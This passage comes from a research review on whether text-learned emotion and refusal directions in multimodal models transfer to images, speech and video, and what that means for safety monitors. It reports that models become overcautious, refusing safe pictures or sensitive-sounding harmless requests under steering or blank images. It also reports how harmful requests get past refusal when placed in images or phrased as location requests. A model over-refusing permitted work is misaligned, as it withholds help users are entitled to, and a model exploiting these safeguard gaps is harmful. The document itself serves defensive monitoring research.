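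A late layer can be good for reading and poor for steering because a probe can use whatever the earlier layers have computed, while steering works by changing what the later layers compute. Layer 27 is the last layer, counting from 0, so steering there has no later layers to change. The model's next-word prediction is also largely fixed by that point. When the researchers converted each layer's activations directly into word predictions, the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 at layer 23.

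The best layers for the three models, with steering measured across several emotions, were as follows.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best steering layer was between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best reading layer was anywhere from 29% to 100%. Wang and colleagues call the steering range an architectural invariant, but three models are too few to establish that, especially as steering barely worked in one of them, MiniCPM, where adding joy directions at four layers raised the probability of joy by only 0.02. Layers that were better for steering also tended to be somewhat better for reading, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.55.

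A company overseeing a model may therefore have to detect a concept at one layer and correct it at another. If researchers try steering only at the layer with the best probe, a failure is also only weak evidence against a shared concept.

### A cosine of 0.2 in thousands of dimensions

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, compared directions learned from text with directions learned from pictures for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They used 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. The text came from three sets of generated stories. The pictures came from two collections of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and two sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of scenes.

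To get a vector for an emotion, the researchers averaged the activations for that emotion and subtracted the average for all six emotions. They then removed the directions along which neutral examples varied most. Across 36 comparisons of stories with pictures, the average cosine similarity between text and image vectors for the same emotion was between 0.15 and 0.31.

A cosine of 0.2, though small, is far above chance when vectors have thousands of numbers. If we choose coordinates so that one vector of length 1 points along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√d.

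In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about 0.58, so a cosine of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. Activations in these models have 4,096 numbers, so chance cosines are typically about 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is nearly 13 times as large. When the researchers replaced the image vectors with random ones, the average cosine was −0.01.

The formula assumes that vectors can point anywhere, but real activations may vary mainly within a much smaller space. If emotion vectors were confined to 100 dimensions, chance cosines would be about 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 would be much weaker evidence of similarity. Xing and colleagues therefore also tested whether the similarity was specific to each emotion. They found the rotation that best matched text vectors to image vectors for five emotions, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four picture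 sources, the sixth emotion's text and image vectors had an average cosine of 0.29 to 0.53 after rotation, well above the results with shuffled emotion labels. For the fourth source, RAF-DB, the average was only 0.08 to 0.21, and four of nine comparisons passed the shuffled-label test.

The test had to leave one emotion out of the fitting. A rotation fitted to all six pairs gave cosines of 0.89 to 0.98, but it also gave 0.86 when the image vectors were random, because with so many dimensions and so few pairs, a rotation can match almost anything. Engineers who align a text monitor with pictures using a handful of examples could mistake a good fit for a working alignment unless they test it on concepts they left out.

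Modality also explains only part of the low cosines. Within a single modality, cosines were 0.60 to 0.71 between vectors from different sets of stories and 0.30 to 0.68 between vectors from different picture sources. In Ministral-3, the emotion vectors from real faces and from generated scenes were about as far apart as the closest text and image vectors in the study. Pictures of frightened faces and of frightening places may therefore produce different vectors for fear. Similarly, a safety probe trained on photographs of weapons could work less well on drawings or diagrams of them.

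### Text vectors that change how a model reads a face

Despite the low cosines, text vectors steered how the models read faces about as well as image vectors did. Xing and colleagues showed each model a face, asked how the person felt, and added an emotion vector to the activations of all the image tokens. In Qwen3-VL, adding a vector learned from AffectNet faces raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 140. It lowered the log-probability of the other five emotions by 1.43. Vectors learned from stories had similar effects in all three models, while random vectors had almost no effect.

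The effect was also fairly selective. On RAF-DB faces, steering Qwen3-VL with image vectors changed the predicted emotion for 47% of pictures but the predicted gender for only 2%. Steering also affected a judgement closer to safety. Adding anger or fear made the model more likely to call the situation dangerous, and adding happiness made it more likely to call the situation safe.

Two vectors can have a low cosine and still have the same effect if later layers use only the part they share. Suppose the text vector for happiness is (0.45, 0.89, 0) and the image vector is (0.45, 0, 0.89). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine is about 0.2. If later layers respond only to the first number, adding either vector has the same effect, because both raise that number by 0.45. The second number might reflect an incidental feature of the stories, such as their style, and the third an incidental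 feature of the photographs, such as camera distance.

A probe that uses the text vector doesn't get the same benefit. It scores a happy picture only a fifth as high as an equally happy story, and the score also depends heavily on the second number, which may vary in pictures for reasons unrelated to happiness. Two vectors can therefore be interchangeable for steering but give very different results when used for detection.

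Two experiments fit this explanation. Xing and colleagues aligned the three models and averaged their vectors across all seven sources to find a small space that the emotions shared. They then split each of Qwen3-VL's own emotion vectors into a part inside this space and a part outside it. The part inside steered slightly better than the whole vector, although it was only about 60% as long. The part outside had very little effect.

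In the second experiment, the researchers moved vectors between models. Vectors from Ministral-3 had cosines near zero with those from Qwen3-VL, and adding them to Qwen3-VL had almost no selective effect. The researchers then learned a rotation between the two models from 3,000 ordinary photographs, without using emotion vectors or labels. After rotation, the average cosine was 0.47 and the vectors raised the matching emotion's log-probability by 3.33. Vectors learned from Ministral-3's text also worked in Qwen3-VL after such a rotation, although their cosines were only 0.18 to 0.29.

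The steering tests provide less evidence about hard cases, because the researchers used only faces that the model had already classified correctly. Detection was weaker even within pictures. When the researchers ranked AffectNet images by Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, 80% of the top 50 showed disgust. But when they used all six vectors to classify every image, they correctly identified only 34% of the disgusted faces. Someone who inspected only a monitor's highest-scoring pictures could easily overestimate its sensitivity.

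The choice of dataset can also change what a category means. In RAF-DB, the top 50 pictures for Qwen3-VL's disgust vector included 23 happy faces, 22 neutral ones and only four disgusted ones. Anger was as rare as disgust in that dataset, yet 72% of the top 50 pictures for its vector were angry faces. Across the models and sources, however, the main axis of variation among emotion vectors had a median correlation of 0.90 with human ratings of valence, while the second axis had a median correlation of 0.58 with arousal. Both emotion studies therefore suggest that the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant carries over more reliably than finer distinctions do.

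### Steering across text and image generation

A more demanding test is whether a vector learned from text can change the pictures a model produces, and whether one learned from pictures can change its text. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tried this on UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which use the same weights to generate both words and pictures, one token at a time.

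For each of eight concepts, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences that differed in one word or short phrase, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". They also edited 100 pictures in two opposite ways, for example to make a person look happier and sadder. They then averaged the difference in activations within the pairs to get a text vector and an image vector for each concept.

They then steered the model's output for 20 neutral prompts at several strengths. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared each output with an unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. The main measure, recovery, is a transferred vector's average success across these strengths divided by that of a vector learned in the output modality. If an image vector succeeds in 80% of pictures and a text vector in 60%, the text vector has a recovery of 75%. The table gives averages over the three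 models and three ranges of layers.

| Concept | Text vector on pictures (%) | Image vector on text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sad or happy | 95 | 95 |
| Young or old | 145 | 60 |
| Clean or dirty | 97 | 69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 106 | 70 |
| Small or large | 112 | 32 |
| Far or near | 93 | 82 |
| Left or right | 8 | 1 |
| Blue or red | 97 | 88 |

Most concepts transferred both ways, though text vectors usually worked better on pictures than image vectors did on text. Recoveries above 100% partly reflect poor image vectors. At middle layers, image vectors steering pictures had an average success of 83% in UniAR but 44% in Emu3.5 and 43% in Liquid, so a text vector could beat them in those two models without working very well. UniAR gives the cleanest comparison, with an average recovery at middle layers of 84% on pictures and 74% on text.

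The best layers also depended on the direction of transfer. Text vectors steered pictures best at middle layers in all three models. Image vectors steered text best at early layers in UniAR and at late layers in the other two. In Liquid, their average recovery rose from 39% at middle layers to 91% at late ones. Someone who tested only the middle layers would have concluded that Liquid's image vectors transfer poorly to text.

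Steering left or right across modalities failed almost completely. It also worked poorly within each modality, so the failure may reflect the models' general weakness with spatial relations more than a lack of shared concepts. Size is a clearer example of uneven transfer. Text vectors could change the size of objects in pictures, but image vectors had little effect on size in text.

Transferred vectors needed a wider range of strengths when the output was a picture. Zeng and colleagues raised the maximum from 10 to 15 in UniAR, from 1.5 to 5 in Emu3.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5 in Liquid when they switched from image vectors to text vectors. They set each range to extend just past the point where the output broke down. A recovery of 84% therefore means that a text vector did almost as well over its own wider range of strengths, not that it had 84% of the effect at the same strength. For written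 output, the ranges were the same for both kinds of vector.

Making a steering vector stronger can compensate for it pointing partly in the wrong direction. In a separate test on written output, averaging a text vector with a random vector of the same length reduced the text vector's success score only from 0.56 to 0.50. Engineers can strengthen a transferred vector until the output changes, but they can't correct a monitor this way. Multiplying all of a monitor's scores by three would raise false alarms along with correct detections unless the threshold also changed.

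Cosine similarity predicted transfer only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between cosine and recovery across all models and layers. In UniAR's middle layers, text and image vectors had a cosine of 0.60 for colour and 0.47 for happiness. The cosine for distance was only 0.03, but distance still transferred well. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for distance had a cosine of −0.01, yet the text vector steered pictures better than the image vector did. Engineers therefore can't judge from cosine alone whether a vector will transfer.

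The same study helps explain why steering transfers better than detection. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy pictures was 53 times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad pictures. Steering can work across such a gap because it adds the same change to any activation, whereas a probe's score depends on where the activation already is.

Even a gap unrelated to happiness could cause serious errors. UniAR's activations have 4,096 numbers, so about 1/64 of a random gap's length would typically lie along the happiness direction learned from text. The gap is 53 times the distance between happy and sad pictures, so it would shift every picture's score by 53/64, or about 0.8, of that distance. The text and image directions have a cosine of 0.47, so the real difference between happy and sad pictures would change the score by only 0.47 of that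 distance. All the pictures could then fall on the same side of a threshold chosen for text.

Some transferred vectors added associations beyond their literal meaning. A vector for formal language made pictures show suits and neatly typeset menus. A vector for French instead of English added mansard roofs and vintage cars, and made people look more feminine. A vector learned from low-resolution pictures made the model write shorter, vaguer descriptions. These associations could help a monitor recognise a concept in an unfamiliar form, but they could also cause false alarms. For example, a probe for criminal slang might react to clothing or neighbourhoods that the model associates with it.

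Earlier work found less sharing. Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which changing a model's factual knowledge through text mostly failed to change its pictures. Another found that text vectors could steer pictures but image vectors steered text poorly. That second study mainly used a model with separate weights for generating words and pictures, which may explain the difference. Models that share weights throughout are still unusual, so these recovery rates may not apply to systems that can read pictures but not generate them in the same way.

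### Facts in text and in pictures of text

Written facts seem to carry over to pictures almost perfectly, as long as the writing is legible. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) gave models invented facts, such as the weight of a nonexistent device, either as text or as an image of the same text. Because the facts were new, the models couldn't answer from memory.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly from both text and images, even with 48 facts on a page. When the researchers made the writing small and blurred, accuracy fell to 15–25% in the cases they list, so the test could detect a real difference. In a harder version, the models had to find six numbers and add them. Gemini scored 100% from text and 99% from images. Claude scored 100% from images but 82.5% from text, mostly because it made small arithmetic errors.

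Li and Shi also converted each layer's activations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B into predictions of the answer. The answer emerged at almost the same depth for both forms, less than one layer apart. Speech gave a similar result in Qwen2.5-Omni, but only with clear recordings. Accuracy was 96% for text, 83% for a robotic voice and 100% for two voices that sounded more natural. If a monitor does badly on speech, the cause may therefore be poor audio quality rather than speech itself.

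This is good evidence that models can extract the same statement from text and from a picture of it, but weaker evidence that a text probe would work on both. Li and Shi used the model's own word predictions, which have to converge when the answers are the same, but the activations could differ considerably before that point. The result also covers only clear writing, and layout can matter a lot. Li and Shi cite a benchmark of arithmetic grids on which one model scored 12.4 from images and 92.8 from the same grids as text.

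To catch harmful writing in pictures, an engineer could have the model transcribe each picture and run an ordinary text monitor on the transcript, which may be simpler than using a shared probe. Li and Shi's main experiment suggests that models are better at transcribing material than at summarising it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed long recordings and documents in one step, it left out about a third of the facts, but its own transcripts contained 361 of the 362 missing ones. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the list of facts came from a similar transcript. Transcription also takes extra computing and offers little help with a photograph that contains no words.

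### A test for a deployed monitor

The four studies support the view that a direction learned in one modality keeps its broad meaning and causal effects in another. They give much less support to the idea that a probe trained on text can distinguish fine categories in pictures or use the same threshold for them. The evidence on thresholds is indirect, since none of the studies measured how many harmful pictures a text-trained monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. A company needs that figure before it relies on such a monitor.

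To measure how well a direction works across modalities, a company could take a probe trained only on text, fix its layer and direction in advance, and test it on photographs, drawings, pictures of text and recordings. Each harmful item should have a harmless partner on the same subject, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the subject alone. The company should also check that the model understands each item.

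The test should compare several monitors on the same pictures:

- the text probe with its original threshold
- the text probe with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless pictures
- a probe trained on separate pictures, with its threshold set the same way
- a text monitor that reads the model's own description of each picture

If the text probe improves greatly with a new threshold and then matches the picture probe, the direction has transferred and only the scores need adjusting. The first position would then be right for that monitor and those concepts. If the picture probe still does much better, the shared part of the concept is too small or too noisy for detection. If both probes do badly but the monitor that reads descriptions does well, the information is available but the probes are probably in the wrong place.

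The company would also need to run the text probe on text from a new source. Otherwise it might attribute to the pictures a drop in performance that any new dataset would cause, as the comparisons between emotion datasets show. It would also need a much larger sample than these studies used. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless pictures would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value. The 125 pictures in the omni-modal study would be expected to produce about one.

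## Does the refusal mechanism learned from text recognise harmful pictures?

Vision-language models refuse far fewer harmful requests when part of the request is in a picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, tested this on 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a collection that gives each request both as text alone and as text with an image. In the image version, the text might ask how to make the object in the picture, and only the picture shows that the object is a weapon. With the image, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32 percentage points in four open models. It fell from 83% to 57% in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and from 69% to 47% in Google's Gemini-3-Flash.

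The red-teaming studies described earlier found no overall advantage for attacks that used images, but the harmful content was often in the text. Putting that content in the picture is a harder test of whether refusal carries over from text to images.

The drop would mean little if the image versions had lost their harmful meaning. Zhang, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions of each harmful request, and both judged at least 97% of the pairs to have the same intent. However, according to the instructions for this comparison, the judges received only the text part of the image version. A request to list the steps of an unnamed activity has no clear intent without its picture, so the 97% is hard to interpret.

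The models' replies are better evidence. GPT-5.4-mini graded the open models' replies to image requests they had not refused, checking each reply against the original text request. On average, 61% of these replies answered the harmful request fully and 31% answered it in part. Only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's replies were full answers, so for that model some of the drop may reflect poor understanding.

The size of the drop also depends on how refusals are counted. LLaVA-1.5 refused about six (0.6%) of the 972 image requests. In a later experiment in the same study, it refused 25% of a subset of 772 requests without any added defence. Under the later experiment's grading instructions, a response that only describes the image counts as a refusal, which may explain the difference.

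### Where refusal begins

The refusal mechanism might not work on requests with images, or it might work but fail to activate. To find out which, Zhang, Li and colleagues first located the mechanism using text requests, because LLaVA-1.5 had refused too few image requests to give a reliable average activation. They took the activation at the last token of each text request, at a layer in the last third of the network where harmless requests and refused harmful ones differed most. From these activations they computed a refusal direction, d, scaled to length 1.

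Next, they measured how far an activation must move along this direction before the model refuses. For each of 20 harmless requests, they added multiples of d to the activation and searched for the smallest multiple that made the model refuse instead of answer. The refusal boundary is the median of these 20 values. For example, if five requests needed multiples of 6, 8, 9, 11 and 30, the boundary would be 9, and the size of the largest multiple would not affect it.

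They found one boundary for text and another for requests with images, because the two needed pushes of different sizes. An image request counts as inside the boundary if

(h − μ_harmless images) · d ≥ τ,

where h is its activation, μ_harmless images is the average activation for harmless image requests, and τ is the boundary for image requests. Its position is therefore measured from the average harmless image request, which matters for comparing this study with others.

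The mechanism worked on requests with images. When the researchers pushed 50 harmless image requests per model by τ along d, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. They refused 0% to 8% after a push of the same size in the opposite direction, and 0% to 18% after a push at right angles to d. The right-angle test is fairly easy to pass, since most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions probably have little effect on refusal. A direction for an unrelated concept would have been a harder test.

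Most harmful image requests did not reach the boundary on their own. The table compares the percentage of harmful requests inside the boundary with the percentage each model refused.

| Model | Text: inside (%) | Text: refused (%) | Image: inside (%) | Image: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31.9 | 41.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.8 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91.6 | 82.0 | 42.6 | 49.8 |
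| Llama 3.2 Vision | 89.0 | 76.2 | 51.9 | 49.3 |

The two percentages are always within 13 points of each other, which supports the idea that crossing the boundary leads to refusal. The evidence would be stronger if the individual requests inside the boundary were also the ones the models refused, but the study reports only totals. The boundary is also approximate, and for images it is probably somewhat too far out. A push equal to the median should flip about half of similar requests, but it flipped more than two-thirds.

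Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the boundary learned from text remains valid for images. Their method supports the narrower conclusion that text and images share the direction but not the boundary. A monitor that reads this direction would need separate thresholds for text and images, as with the probes in the previous section.

Such a monitor could even catch image requests that the model fails to refuse, if its threshold were set below the model's own boundary. This is difficult because harmful and harmless requests lie much closer together for images than for text.

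An earlier study suggests that in some models the two groups overlap too much for this to work. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They made a text version of each image input by replacing the picture with a caption of similar meaning. A probe trained on the text versions was right about 90% of the time on text but about 60% of the time on image inputs. It labelled about 70% of the unsafe image inputs as safe. A new threshold would hardly have helped, because even a probe trained on the image inputs was right only about 65% of the time.

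Zou and colleagues found that pictures moved activations towards the safe side, even when the picture was blank. Sets of inputs that moved further in that direction also got past the models' refusals more often. They proposed removing only the part of the movement that lies along the safety direction, so that the model keeps the other information from the picture.

### Centring with coloured images

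D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found the opposite displacement in newer models. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, they asked the models to describe pictures from ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The request is always harmless, so any reason to refuse must come from the picture. This tests recognition of harmful pictures more directly than MM-SafetyBench does.

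They computed refusal directions from text alone, using up to 100 harmful instructions that a model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. They then amplified whatever component each picture's activation already had along the direction:

h′ = h + α(h · d)d,

where α sets the strength. At most layers of the three models they examined, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. The text direction evidently does respond to harm in pictures. But the models also began to refuse many safe pictures, and at one layer of Gemma 3 they refused 96.4% of them.

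This happened because activations for pictures had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction whether or not the picture was safe, so amplifying that component pushed all of them towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues' remedy, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), starts by averaging a model's activations on 128 randomly coloured images. These images show nothing in particular, so the average, μ, should capture the effect of having a picture at all. Subtracting μ from an activation is called centring.

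The researchers write the rest of the method in two steps, first multiplying d by the centred score and then rescaling the result to a length r. The score cancels out, so apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the correction is

h′ = h + r d if (h − μ) · d > 0, and h′ = h otherwise.

Here r is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for text the model accepts and one for text it refuses. Suppose a safe picture scores 6 along the direction, an unsafe one scores 8 and the average coloured image scores 7. Without centring, both pictures get a push because both scores are positive. Centring subtracts the average, which changes the scores to −1 and 1, so only the unsafe picture gets a push.

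The comparison with zero acts as a classification step, although D'Incà and colleagues say that the method has no explicit one. For a given r, a picture that scores 0.1 is steered as strongly as one that scores 10. MARS is in effect a monitor that has its threshold set at the average coloured image and triggers steering whenever it flags a picture. Its results are therefore evidence about detection as well as correction.

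The table shows how often five models refused to describe pictures from ViSU. Each cell gives the percentage for safe pictures, then for unsafe ones.

| Model | No steering | Steering without centring | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
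| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Centring made the most difference in Molmo2, which refused nearly every picture without it. Using eight coloured images instead of 128 still gave most of the benefit, with Molmo2 refusing 4.4% of safe pictures and 63.7% of unsafe ones.

In the two Qwen models, centring reduced refusals of unsafe pictures as well as safe ones. This looks partly like a shift in the refusal threshold, with fewer false alarms but more misses. InternVL still refused about one safe picture in ten, which would be far too many for a general assistant. The measurements are also somewhat crude, because a reply counts as a refusal only if it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry".

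The text direction also worked on video, though unevenly. On harmful videos with harmless-sounding requests, MARS raised refusals from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a weakly trained model, had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions, but a direction based on those 33 refusals still raised its refusals of unsafe ViSU pictures by 28 points.

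MARS sharply reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, from 50.8% to 38.2%. On a harder version, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. The model lost about a quarter of its correct answers on the first benchmark and nearly a third on the second, which is more than the "modest over-refusal" that D'Incà and colleagues describe. The other four models scored within 0.1 points of their original results.

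Qwen3.5's low refusal rate on safe ViSU pictures did not predict this drop. Perhaps pages of diagrams and charts differ so much from plain colours that they score above zero for reasons unrelated to harm. Centring did not cause the drop, since the harder benchmark score was also low without it, at 25.8%. A company that tested a correction only on ordinary photographs could miss a large loss of usefulness on other kinds of pictures.

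### Opposite displacements

Zou and colleagues found that a model represents pictures as safer than equivalent text, while D'Incà and colleagues found that all pictures shift a model towards refusal. These findings differ partly because the studies measure from different reference points.

Suppose that harmless text averages 10 along the refusal direction and refused text averages 20. Harmless pictures average 11, harmful pictures average 13, and the model refuses a request with a picture only at 18 or above. Both kinds of picture lean towards refusal when measured from zero, as in a raw cosine, but look safe when measured from 15, the midpoint between the two kinds of text. Zhang, Li and colleagues measure from the average harmless picture, which puts harmful pictures 2 units towards refusal when they need to be 7. All three descriptions fit the same model. If coloured images average 12,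 centring on that average puts harmful pictures on the refusal side and harmless pictures on the other.

The models' behaviour supports this reading. Without steering, the five models in the MARS study refused at most 0.5% of safe pictures. If a high cosine with the refusal direction meant that a model would refuse, they would have refused far more of them. The high cosine is mainly a problem when a steering method amplifies it.

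The models also seem to differ in how they respond to pictures. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to every request in a set and compared refusals with and without it. The text contained the whole request, so the image added no information about what the user wanted.

With the blank image, three of the four commercial models tested refused harmless but sensitive-sounding requests much more often. The refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o-mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change. The image hardly affected refusals of plainly neutral requests, except in Flash-Lite, so it seems to have lowered the models' threshold for refusing, which mostly affects requests already close to that threshold.

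The same image had the opposite effect on two open models. Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers to 48% of harmful requests without the image and 81% with it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rose by 39 percentage points. A third open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, behaved like the commercial ones. Its refusals of sensitive-sounding requests rose by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs. The researchers ran the open models themselves, without a moderation layer, so a company's external filters can't explain these opposite results.

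In two models, the effect of pictures on refusal matches their effect on activations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zou and colleagues found that even blank pictures move activations towards the safe side, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank picture makes refusal less likely. In Qwen3-VL-8B, activations for pictures lean towards refusal, and a blank picture makes refusal more likely. This match suggests that the models themselves differ, as well as the reference points. But the evidence covers only two models, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not measure activations.

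For Qwen2.5-VL, the presence of a picture is only part of the problem. Adding a blank image barely changed how often it refused sensitive-sounding requests (38% without the image and 37% with it) or gave harmful answers (4% and 7%), but its refusals fell by 32 percentage points when part of a harmful request was moved into the image. These results come from two studies that used different requests, but most of the fall is probably due to the model having to recognise harm in the picture instead of the text. Subtracting the average effect of a picture would do little to reverse it.

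Reusing a correction after an upgrade is also risky because Qwen models differ. Across three successive generations of similarly sized models, the blank image raised refusals of sensitive-sounding requests by 8, 1 and 28 points, and only the last increase was statistically significant.

Even within one model, the effect depends on the image. Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one. Qwen3-VL refused 16 points more often with a blank image 1,536 pixels square than with one 256 pixels square. Adding the same number of tokens of irrelevant text did not raise refusals above the level without an image, so the extra input length does not explain the increase.

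This matters for centring, which treats the effect of a picture as a constant. Averaging over random colours should account for colour, but a set of small coloured images might give the wrong baseline for a large photograph. D'Incà and colleagues varied the number of coloured images but do not report testing different image sizes. Engineers could check this with little effort by computing a separate average for each common image size.

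Models also differ in how well a refusal direction separates refusals from answers. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three models on ordinary questions about pictures, first without and then with an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain. For each model, it computed a direction from the questions the model declined and those it still answered. The direction separated the two groups clearly in Qwen3-VL, moderately in LLaVA-1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision.

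Weakening the refusal-related part of the activations nevertheless restored answers in all three models. As with emotions, a direction can be useful for changing behaviour but poor for detecting it. A monitor based on this direction might work in Qwen3-VL and fail in Phi-3-Vision.

### Repair by training

Instead of correcting activations each time a model runs, developers can train the model to place harmful image requests inside the boundary. This is the purpose of MMAligner. For each harmful image request, let δ be its distance past the boundary, negative if it falls short. With the weights that Zhang, Li and colleagues chose, training minimises

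0.5 ln(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 max(0, δ)².

The first part is large when a request falls short of the boundary. The second grows when a request goes too far past it, which could damage the model's ability to write sensible replies. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ(1 + e^δ) = 5, so the two parts balance at a δ of about 1.2, slightly inside the boundary. Other terms penalise any change in the activations for harmless image requests.

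The researchers trained the four open models on 200 pairs of requests and tested them on the other 772 harmful image requests. The average refusal rate rose from 38% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example refusals reached 67% with the same amount of data, and training only the projector, which passes image information to the language model, reached 71%. Scores on a general image benchmark fell by about 1% on average, and no model refused more than 3.3% of the harmless image requests in a separate test.

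Zou and colleagues had found LLaVA-1.5's safe and unsafe image inputs hard to tell apart, but after training, the model refused all the harmful requests in the test and none of the harmless ones. It must have had access to enough information to separate them, even if a probe on its original activations could not. Some of that information may have been specific to the benchmark, such as its typical subjects and phrasing.

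Much of the improvement seems to carry over to other collections. Refusals rose from 36% to nearly 100% on VLGuard, a different set of harmful image requests, and from 24% to 75% on SaLAD, which covers everyday situations. Every model's refusal rate on SaLAD is a multiple of 5%, so that test may have used as few as 20 requests per model.

The repair also survived later training fairly well. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary examples, the repaired models still refused 83% of harmful image requests on average. Models that had learned from example refusals refused 44% after the same fine-tuning. This durability matters because companies often adapt an open model to their own tasks after its safety training.

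The comparison with methods that correct activations while the model runs is less reliable. Zhang, Li and colleagues report an average of 63% for the method of Zou and colleagues. But the version they tested moves activations along the main axis of difference between pictures and text, whereas Zou and colleagues proposed removing only the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test MARS.

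A larger gap in the evidence is the effect on borderline requests. The MMAligner study's examples of harmless requests concern subjects such as economic growth and vaccination, which are far from borderline. The blank-image experiments show that a model can keep answering such requests and still refuse many more harmless questions about privacy or self-harm. A repair that deliberately moves activations towards refusal needs testing on those questions.

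MMAligner also depends on the model having learned to refuse the same kind of harm in text. Zhang, Li and colleagues exclude harms that exist only in the picture, such as explicit images, because the model may have no learned refusal for MMAligner to reactivate. The MARS results on ViSU suggest that a direction learned from text can detect some harmful pictures anyway, though the share it missed ranged from about a fifth to more than half, depending on the model.

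Models can refuse harmful requests less often when asked for a location in a picture, which a robot or computer program could act on, than when asked for a written answer about the same picture. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 15,401 matched pairs of requests that differed only in the form of the answer. Averaged across five models, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for locations, depending on the kind of harm. In one set, Qwen3-VL refused 78.0% of harmful requests for written answers and 9.7% of those for locations.

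Both versions use the same picture, so the picture's effect on activations can't explain this gap. The researchers placed each request on a scale along the text refusal direction, with harmless text at 0 and harmful text at 1. Harmful requests for locations were closer to 0 than the same requests for written answers. A monitor that uses this direction might therefore miss a dangerous instruction to a robot even if it detects the same request in a conversation.

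Training moved harmful requests towards 1 while harmless ones stayed near 0, but the result depended on the form of the training examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen3-VL refused in three test sets covering direct harm, social bias and physical danger.

| Safety training | Location requests (%) | Written-answer requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 9.7 / 15.0 / 4.9 | 78.0 / 88.8 / 45.7 |
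| Written answers only | 1.8 / 0.0 / 3.0 | 86.5 / 88.3 / 63.4 |
| Locations only | 94.2 / 91.7 / 71.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 / 84.8 |
| Both | 96.5 / 92.8 / 68.9 | 92.9 / 93.0 / 79.9 |

Training on written answers did not improve refusals for locations, but training on locations improved refusals for both. The comparison isn't quite even, because there were 20 example refusals for written answers and 100 for locations. Still, the 20 examples were enough to improve written refusals in two of the three sets, so the smaller number of examples probably doesn't fully explain the lack of benefit for locations.

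The training examples also affected how often the model refused harmless requests. On a separate benchmark of harmless requests, all with written answers, refusals rose from 15.3% to 24.7% after training on both forms and to 55.0% after training on locations only, which included no harmless examples with written answers. Removing a different group of harmless examples made the model refuse every harmless location request in the social bias set. Developers who train refusals on one form therefore need harmless examples of the other forms the model will encounter, even if the refusals themselves carry over.

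### Testing whether one correction can serve all models

One fixed vector is unlikely to correct every model, since a blank image pushes some models towards refusal and others away from it. A procedure that measures and removes the displacement in each model might still work for all of them. MARS is such a procedure, but D'Incà and colleagues tested it mainly on recent models and not on Pixtral, where a blank image greatly weakened refusal.

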